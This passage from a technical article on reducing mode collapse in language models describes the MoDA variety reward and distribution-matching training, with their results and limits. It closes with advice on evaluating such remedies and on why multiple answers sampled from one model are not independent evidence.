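where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. Using the nearest answer prevents five near copies from earning a high reward because the sixth is unusual. An answer earns the variety reward only if its quality passes a threshold, which the researchers set for each prompt by scoring five answers from the original model. Penalties discourage the model from seeming varied by switching language or writing at great length.

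After this training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 before. On the tests of variety, its mean embedding distance was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best rival method. The count of shades is more convincing than this second result, which is unsurprising because MoDA's reward uses embedding distance. The model's average score on a set of tests for general ability also rose by 10.3 percentage points. When the user leaves out the role number, the model answers in its standard way, which suits questions with one right answer.

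*Beyond Mode Collapse*, by Li and colleagues, takes a different approach called *distribution matching*. For each group of sampled solutions with rewards $r_i$, it sets the target shares

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. Training then adds a penalty to the usual GRPO objective for the squared difference between these shares and the model's own. Equally good solutions get equal targets, however often the model produced them before.

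Besides its gain on text puzzles, the method scored 43.1% on puzzles presented as images, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, and improved mathematical reasoning by 2.0%. These figures measure solution quality, so they are only indirect evidence of variety.

The match is also loose, because the method calculates the model's shares from the average log-probability per token. Suppose two solutions of 100 tokens have averages of −0.5 and −0.6. The method gives them shares of about 52% and 48%, but the model is about 22,000 times as likely to write the first as the second. The penalty also can't protect a solution that never appears in a sampled group.

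### Checking that a remedy worked

The test should match how people will use the answers. If each customer sees one suggested shop name, the tester should collect one name per conversation and run the same number of conversations before and after the change.

The first step is to group the answers by content and compare the effective numbers. Embedding distance isn't enough, because in the metaphor experiment it rose clearly while the number of ideas may not have changed. The groups should include answers outside any list of banned ones, or the test will miss new answers that become common.

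The next step is to have people compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues did this with three readers, the readers judged the names chosen with the running count more natural in six comparisons and less natural in two, with four ties. That is too few comparisons to establish an improvement, but they show no sign of serious harm. For names, an easier check is the share found in public registers, which revealed the damage done by the ban.

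When there is a target distribution, it's worth comparing each answer's share with it, using data that the remedy didn't use. It's also worth rerunning some questions that have one right answer, to check that those answers haven't started to vary.

### Why widened answers are not independent evidence

If a user asks for five suppliers with probabilities, supplier B may appear only because the prompt asked for five, so its presence doesn't show that the model is uncertain about supplier A. Semantic entropy calculated from such a list would partly reflect the request for five answers. Fifty lists contain 250 answers, but these aren't independent, because the answers within each list influence one another and all the lists come from a model with the same gaps in its knowledge.

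The same is true of simulated respondents drawn from a distribution the model has estimated. In the test by Jang and colleagues, such estimates put an average of 22% of answers in the wrong category, and drawing more respondents wouldn't change that.
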